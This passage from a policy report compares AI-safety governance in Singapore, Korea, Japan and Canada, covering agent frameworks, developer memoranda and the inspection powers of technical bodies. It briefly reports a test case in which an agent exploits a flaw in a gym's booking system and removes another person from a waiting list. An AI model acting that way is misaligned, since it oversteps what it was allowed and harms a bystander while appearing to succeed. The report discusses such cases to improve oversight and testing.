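A travel company could follow these steps by letting an agent search for flights but not pay for them. The agent would stop before each purchase and show an employee the price and refund rules. Customers would know from the start that they were dealing with software. Teo advised companies to begin with low-risk tasks that people feel comfortable about, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

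The opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability without requiring companies to disclose their agents, and what would make the framework enforceable in high-risk industries. MDDI (2026) replied in May that companies should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users about the agents. It said it would work with other regulators to monitor how industries used agents and adjust the framework, but it named no event that would make the rules binding.

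The framework may be very helpful to a careful company, but its main weakness, as Lim's question shows, is that a careless one can ignore it without breaking any law. In July Teo said that the risks from agents were "honestly not completely well understood", according to a Business Times report carried in Singapore Law Watch's *Privacy and Data Protection Law* (2026). That uncertainty is a reason to keep detailed rules flexible, but it also makes information from developers more valuable, and a voluntary framework does not guarantee that they will provide it.

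On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, with contributions from Singapore's institute. It shows companies how to identify an agent's risks, design tests, study the results and logs, and keep testing after launch. Like the director of Korea's institute, IMDA wants testers to follow an agent through the whole task, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

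In one of IMDA's examples, an agent exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system and took another person off the waiting list. A tester who looked only at the result would see a successful booking. Singapore's computer-crime law might not help much either, because it punishes people who knowingly gain unauthorised access, and the user may only have asked for a place in a class.

On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, accredited five private testing firms for one year. Accreditation helps a bank or hospital find a competent tester, but it gives testers no right to examine a system unless its owner hires them. A separate group of more than 20 experts will recommend ways for telecoms and media companies to resist AI-assisted attacks, in a report due in the first half of 2027.

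Ministers have begun to speak about stronger rules. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. In October she called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, but added that malicious users can get around them by using openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). This limits what Singapore could achieve by regulating developers, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

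Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more specific proposal on 28 October, at a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong said that governments rely on developers for what they know about the safety of frontier models, and that near misses may not trigger any existing duty to report. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he suggested a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange information securely. The pilot would help governments share what they know, but it would not by itself require developers to report incidents to them.

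A week later the government told Parliament that it was still working with industry, regulators and foreign partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

### The memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic

IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. They will research AI safety together, share information and develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. Part of the research is on agents and on methods for evaluating models, including how safely they operate in different languages.

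The part about access is the least definite. Microsoft agreed to help work out how trusted outsiders might get access to models like its unreleased ones, but it did not promise to hand over its own. IMDA said earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not a leading developer of frontier models. It said it chose Microsoft because the company builds its own models and its cloud service offers those of other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a cloud customer can test a model that is already on sale, but normally only the model's developer can decide to share it before release or remove its safeguards.

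Four months later Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore did not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Any organisation could apply to a programme that gives verified users access for cybersecurity work.

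Singapore had more to offer Anthropic than most small countries. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. These ties did not secure early access, but they give the state an interest in Anthropic's success as an investor and a customer.

### A chatbot that leaks personal data

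Suppose an American company with no office in Singapore sells a chatbot there. Its annual turnover in Singapore is S$40 million. A fault lets some users read other people's conversations, including the names and health questions of 20,000 people in Singapore.

1. **The report.** The company must tell the Personal Data Protection Commission about a leak this large within three days of assessing that it is serious enough to report. It must normally tell the people affected too.
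2. **The investigation.** The commission orders the company to produce its security records and explain what it knew about the fault. Inspectors could enter an office in Singapore, but they have no authority to enter the one in San Francisco.
3. **The order.** The records show that an engineer had warned about the fault and the company had released the feature anyway. The commission orders it to stop disclosing the conversations and protect them properly.
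4. **The penalty.** The maximum is 10% of turnover in Singapore, or S$4 million. This is about 150 times the largest fine under Korea's AI Basic Act.

The commission has used most of these powers without any AI law. The company's main defence is that it is based abroad, since the commission might struggle to collect the money from a company with no assets in Singapore. But a company with thousands of paying customers there has good reason to settle.

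If a Singapore bank had bought the model and run the chatbot itself, the commission would look first at the bank. The developer might have fewer duties if it only processed the data on the bank's behalf, or none if it never received the data.

### A dangerous model that has broken no rule

Suppose the same company releases a model that protects personal data perfectly. Researchers at Singapore's institute test it from an ordinary account and find signs that it can plan an attack on the control systems of a power station. They want to know how far this ability goes, so IMDA asks the company for a version without safeguards and for the company's own test results, but the company declines.

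The Personal Data Protection Commission has no misuse of data to investigate. The Online Safety Commission has no abusive post to remove and no victim to report one. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity has no attack or attempted attack to investigate, only a product that might help with one. The company does not have to explain its refusal, and it can keep selling the model in Singapore.

The government could still stop its own agencies from buying the model, warn the public or ask Britain's institute whether it knew more. The Cyber Security Agency could press the power companies to improve their defences. Singapore responded in much the same way when Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised fears of cyberattacks in the spring of 2026. The opposition politician Louis Chua asked whether the government had access to the model, according to the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions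 and written questions* (2026). In its advice on AI-enabled cyber risks, MDDI told organisations to find their forgotten systems, install security updates faster and monitor their networks continuously.

If someone then used the model to attack a power station, the commissioner could investigate, demand the attacker's chat logs from the developer and order steps to contain the attack. The developer's earlier test results might also become relevant evidence, several months after IMDA first asked for them.

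## When a technical body is allowed to inspect

All four countries let technical specialists inspect companies in other industries, and most of those specialists work for a body that cannot punish anyone. Five examples show how a law can guarantee a technical body access without making it a regulator.

| Inspector | Statute | Who sends the inspector | What the inspector may do | Who decides on orders and penalties |
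|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, Japan | Consumer Product Safety Act | The economy minister | Enter premises, examine products and records | The minister gives orders, and courts impose fines |
| Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety | Nuclear Safety Act | The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | Review designs, inspect reactors | The commission |
| Measurement Canada | Weights and Measures Act | The industry ministry | Enter businesses, test pumps and scales | The ministry for small penalties, courts for larger ones |
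| Outside auditors, Singapore | Cybersecurity Act | The infrastructure's owner, or the Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Examine systems and records | The commissioner gives orders, and courts impose punishments |
| IPA, Japan | Safety laws for electricity and gas | The economy minister | Find the cause of a serious cyber incident | The minister gives orders, and courts impose fines |

### How the inspectors get in

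The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) is the closest model for a Japanese AI institute with inspectors. It tests consumer products and works out why they caused fires or injuries. Like IPA, it is an incorporated administrative agency that METI supervises. Article 41 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the economy minister send ministry officials to inspect a manufacturer's factory or warehouse, or instruct NITE to do so instead. The minister tells NITE where to inspect, and NITE reports what it finds.

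If a heater leaks carbon monoxide, the minister can order the manufacturer to recall it. A company that defies the order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen, the same maximum as in the planned amendment to Japan's AI law. Refusing to let inspectors in is also an offence.

Under Article 111 of the Nuclear Safety Act, Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission can entrust safety reviews and inspections to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS). KINS engineers check a reactor during its regular shutdowns, and the commission then decides whether the operator may restart it. Operators have little reason to keep the engineers out, because a reactor earns no revenue while it is shut down.

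Measurement Canada checks fuel pumps, shop scales and other devices that determine what customers pay. It is an agency inside the industry ministry, like Canada's institute, and has no separate legal personality. But unlike the institute's staff, its inspectors have powers under the Weights and Measures Act to enter a petrol station, test a pump and stop the owner using one that gives short measure. The ministry can impose penalties of up to C$2,000, while courts can fine repeat offenders up to C$50,000. Private firms authorised by Measurement Canada do much of the routine testing, but only government inspectors can enforce the law.

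In Singapore, the company under inspection usually hires the inspector. The owner of critical information infrastructure must have it audited at least every two years, by an auditor whom the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has approved or appointed. The owner sends the report to the Commissioner, who can order another audit if the owner seems to have broken the rules or given false information. Obstructing an audit can lead to a prison sentence.

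The commissioner can also appoint outside technical experts to help investigate an attack. If criminals used an AI model to attack a power station, the commissioner could appoint a researcher from Singapore's institute, and the institute would need no new powers.

IPA has a similar job in Japan. Since December 2023, the economy minister has been able to ask it to find the cause of a serious cyber incident at an electricity, gas or high-pressure gas operator. If an attack shut down a gas plant, IPA would trace how the attackers got in, and METI would decide what the operator had to change. IPA could not use this role to examine a developer before anyone had used its model in an attack.

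### The technical body examines and the ministry orders

In four of the five examples, the inspectors gather the evidence and a minister, commissioner or regulator decides how to act on it. This lets the technical body hire engineers on its own terms, while the decision to close a plant stays with someone politically accountable. Measurement Canada is the exception, because the same ministry tests a pump and penalises its owner. The planned Canadian AI commissioner would also have tested systems from inside that ministry.

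The arrangement works partly because these inspectors have advantages that AI testers lack. AI testers cannot buy an unreleased model the way NITE can buy a suspect heater in a shop. The reactors that KINS inspects need the commission's permission to run, while an AI developer in any of the four countries can release a model without a licence. A developer's records and computers may also be in California, whereas a reactor or a fuel pump stays in the country.

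A power to inspect AI developers would depend much more on the penalty for refusing than a power to inspect nuclear reactors does. A reactor operator that obstructs an inspection risks losing its licence to operate, whereas a foreign AI developer would weigh a fine against the risk of letting outsiders see its most valuable product.

### What a Korean ministry can hand to an outside body

In Korea, any measure that restricts people's rights or imposes duties on them needs a basis in an act. This rule is Article 8 of the Framework Act on Administration, printed in the Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), a handbook for officials who work on legislation. The Korean government's guide to drafting laws applies the rule to inspections. Because a company must allow inspectors into its offices, the act itself must grant the power to send them, and a presidential decree is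 not enough.

The Framework Act on Administrative Investigations sets general rules for how officials investigate, but according to the guide it does not authorise any particular inspection. It also sets no penalty for a company that refuses one. Article 43 of the AI Basic Act provides no penalty for refusing a fact-finding investigation, so the Framework Act was the most likely place to find one. The lack of a penalty is unusual, because the guide describes a fine for refusal as normal practice.

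Article 6(3) of the Government Organization Act lets a government agency entrust tasks such as investigation, inspection and testing to an outside corporation, part of one or an individual, but only if the tasks do not directly concern people's rights and duties. A laboratory test on a sample easily meets this condition, but an inspection that a company must accept is hard to reconcile with it, because accepting the inspection is itself a duty.

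Under the drafting guide, however, the ministry can entrust a task together with the powers it needs if an outside body cannot do the task properly without demanding documents or questioning people. The guide's example is the Korea Workers' Compensation and Welfare Service, a public corporation that handles state payments to workers whose employers have not paid them. The labour ministry has entrusted it with powers to demand records, enter premises and ask questions, but only as far as that work requires.

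The government's drafting guide discourages the more direct solution of passing an act that gives an outside body government powers of its own. Korea has done this for a few special bodies, including the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects banks, but an AI bill that did the same for the institute would go against the guide's advice.

### Whether the ministry could send Korea's institute now

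The science ministry probably could not send the institute to conduct a fact-finding investigation under Article 40 today. The institute would need a valid entrustment because the minister holds the investigative authority, as IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* confirms.

Any inspection role for Korea's AI safety institute would most likely come through Article 39 of the AI Basic Act, headed "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. The heading follows the drafting guide, under which other government bodies can receive authority but outside bodies can receive only tasks. ETRI is a corporation outside the government, so its institute could receive at most the task of examining a company. The ministry would keep the power to issue corrective orders and fines.

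An act can permit entrustment in general terms, but the decree must then specify which task goes to which body. If the decree leaves the choice to the minister, it must require the minister to publish that choice. The ministry does not appear to have announced that it has entrusted Article 40 investigations to the institute or to ETRI. The changes to the decree due in July 2026 were meant to strengthen the AI industry, according to Shin & Kim.

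The amendment needed depends on the scope of Article 39. If the article covers the ministry's tasks in general, the government could add investigations to the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. If it covers only certain tasks, and investigations are not among them, the Assembly would have to amend the Act.

The institute's lack of legal personality should not prevent it from being entrusted with tasks, because Article 6(3) allows tasks to be entrusted to part of a corporation. The guide also reproduces a health decree that lists government-funded research institutes among the eligible bodies. However, the decree refers to institutes under a general act, and science and technology institutes such as ETRI fall under a separate one. Article 41 of the AI Basic Act deals with treating people as public officials when courts apply penalties. Korean laws often include such a rule so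 that an outside body's staff can be punished for taking bribes in the same way as officials, so its inclusion suggests that the drafters expected outsiders to do some of the work.

A well-designed amendment would begin with a technical task, such as checking the risk reports that developers of the largest models must submit under Article 32. The ministry could entrust this task to the institute, along with the necessary powers to demand records and inspect premises. This would follow the guide's example more closely than having the institute look for every kind of breach.

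Only Korea's National Assembly could add a fine for refusing to cooperate. The Assembly would also be wise to add a right to test the model, as the amendments to Canada's lapsed bill did.

In the meantime, the institute can help with investigations led by officials. The officials could demand a developer's test results and ask the institute to interpret them. They might also bring an institute researcher along, because the general law on investigations defines an investigator broadly enough to include someone who is not an official. A company might object to the researcher's presence if Article 40 allows only the ministry's own officials to enter, so it would be safer for the researcher to analyse the records afterwards.

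Entrustment would also make the institute an administrative agency for the entrusted work, according to the definition that the Ministry of Government Legislation reproduces. Under Korean law, the institute would do that work in its own name and on its own responsibility, although the ministry would remain ultimately responsible. Its demands would have to be proportionate, and companies could formally challenge its decisions. Araujo and colleagues thought the early institutes had benefited from avoiding this sort of procedure.

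### Whether companies share less with a body that can punish them

People who want to keep testing separate from enforcement argue that developers will tell a research partner things they would not tell an enforcement agency. A developer that shares an embarrassing test result with an institute may get useful advice. If the institute could also fine it for the fault, the developer's lawyers would probably tell its engineers to say as little as possible.

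IPA's experience supports this. Since 2011 it has run a scheme in which companies in industries such as electricity, chemicals and cars tell each other about cyberattacks. Members sign confidentiality agreements, and IPA removes details that could identify the victim before passing a report on. The companies would probably share less if a report could lead to a fine. But they also receive warnings about attacks on others, whereas a leading AI developer may already know more about its model than any institute could tell it.

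Japan's product-safety system requires manufacturers and importers to report serious accidents to the government, while METI asks them to report lesser ones to NITE. An AI law could similarly require reports of serious incidents and let an institute collect voluntary reports of near misses. The definition of a serious incident would then matter a great deal, because a near miss with a frontier model might be much more important than a minor accident with a household appliance.

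Companies may hide problems from a strong regulator, as happened in the Korean nuclear industry. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all electrical power for 12 minutes during maintenance. Plant managers had a legal duty to report the failure but concealed it for about a month, until a local politician heard rumours and asked questions. Fear of punishment may well have encouraged them to keep quiet.

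However, the managers probably would not have told a body with no powers either, since they had their careers and the plant's reputation to protect. Once the regulator learned of the incident, it could investigate and keep the reactor shut. A voluntary partner would have had to ask the same managers for an explanation. The case is good evidence that a duty to report needs other checks, such as whistleblower protection, but not that there should be no duty.

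### Whether promoters can police an industry

A ministry responsible for an industry's growth may also be reluctant to punish it. The strongest evidence for this comes from the nuclear industry. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima disaster found that the regulators had become too close to the industry and lacked the expertise to challenge it.

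Japan responded by creating a nuclear regulator outside METI. In 2014 the regulator absorbed the technical organisation that had supported nuclear inspections, to strengthen its expertise. Japan therefore separated enforcement from the promotion of nuclear power but brought it closer to testing. This weakens the claim that technical staff always work better outside the regulator.

Korea made a similar separation in October 2011. Until then, the science ministry had both supported nuclear research and regulated nuclear safety. The government moved regulation to the commission that now sends KINS to inspect reactors.

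Korea's AI law gives the present science ministry the same two roles. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry coordinates AI policy across the government, enforces the AI Basic Act and is responsible for operating the institute. Since October 2025 the science minister has also been a deputy prime minister with a statutory duty to coordinate AI policy. Moving inspections to ETRI would not remove the conflict between the roles, because the ministry would still decide whether to act on an unfavorable report.

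A ministry that both regulates and supports companies does not always want weak rules. Park attributes Korea's early move towards a broad, European-style law partly to the leading regulatory agency's institutional incentives. A ministry can gain staff and influence from a new law, yet enforce it gently to avoid harming the companies it supports. The grace period fits that explanation, but also the simpler one that companies needed time to understand vague duties.

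Measurement Canada shows that a ministry that promotes business can sometimes also police it effectively. The industry ministry has little reason to protect a petrol station that cheats its customers, because honest stations lose business to it. Favouritism is also harder to hide when a test has a clear right answer. Decisions about a frontier model are much harder to check from outside, and a single developer may matter to the government's industrial strategy.

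ITIF would leave enforcement to the ministries that know each field, such as medicine, finance or transport. That would partly separate enforcement from the ministry that promotes AI, but it would leave the same gap for general-purpose models as Japan's industry laws do.

This argument is about who should give orders, not about whether developers should have to cooperate with testers. An independent commission could send an institute's staff to inspect a developer and then decide on sanctions itself, as Korea's nuclear commission does with KINS.

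### What happens when voluntary information runs out

The argument for compulsory inspection is that voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a test could delay a valuable product or reveal a serious fault. Britain's institute lost early access to American models for 17 days in 2026, and Kim Myung-joo still considers access an unsolved problem for Korea's institute. The older industries offer more evidence of what happens when inspectors or officials depend on what companies choose to do.

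Between 1985 and 2005, 21 people in Japan died of carbon monoxide poisoning in accidents involving gas water heaters made by Paloma. The government did not reveal the pattern until 2006. The company's silence was part of the problem, but officials had also received reports of some accidents and failed to connect them. Parliament then made reporting compulsory. Since May 2007, manufacturers and importers have had to report a serious accident within ten days of learning of it.

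The government can therefore look for patterns even if a manufacturer thinks each accident was the user's fault. An AI developer could also wrongly blame users for a series of strange failures by its agents. If developers had to report these failures, outsiders who read the reports might see what the failures had in common.

Canada also moved from voluntary to mandatory inspection of fuel pumps, although the only risk was that customers would lose money. Until August 2014, the law did not generally require owners to have pumps inspected regularly once they were in use. Owners must now have them inspected every two years. Careful owners had already been testing their pumps, so the new rule mainly affected those who would not have done so voluntarily.

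Testing alone may not lead to repairs. In 2018, hackers stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public health-care institutions. The official inquiry found that a security test in early 2017 had identified several weaknesses in the network, but that the company running the systems had not fixed them properly. The testers had enough access to find the problems, but nobody made sure they were fixed.

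Compulsory tests can also fail if the inspectors rely on documents that the company supplies. In 2013 Korea's nuclear regulator received a tip that a testing firm had forged the results for safety cables in several reactors. The forged papers had already passed the checks meant to catch them. The regulator shut down two working reactors so the operator could replace the cables. An AI institute that only read developers' risk reports could make the same mistake, so a right to repeat some of the tests would be more useful than a longer report.

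The evidence for some compulsion is stronger than the evidence for letting testers impose penalties. Japan's and Korea's technical bodies can do their work while another body gives the orders. But the Korean drafting guide recommends handing over related powers together, because dividing them among several bodies can cause confusion. The split could also slow the response to an emergency, since an institute that finds a dangerous fault might have to wait days for a ministry to understand it.

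A law could reduce that delay by setting a deadline for the ministry to respond to an urgent finding. It could also bar the ministry from fining a company based on information the company had volunteered, unless the company had concealed a serious incident. Developers could then keep discussing early results with the institute, and the ministry could still demand records if they stopped.

IPA already cooperates confidentially with companies while working for a ministry that enforces rules. Its information-sharing scheme continued after the agency began investigating serious incidents in December 2023. This is only modest evidence that companies will accept both roles in one agency, because the investigations cover rare events in a few industries. Japan's planned AI law would be a harder test, since developers that voluntarily share models with the institute could face penalties based partly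 on what its staff found.
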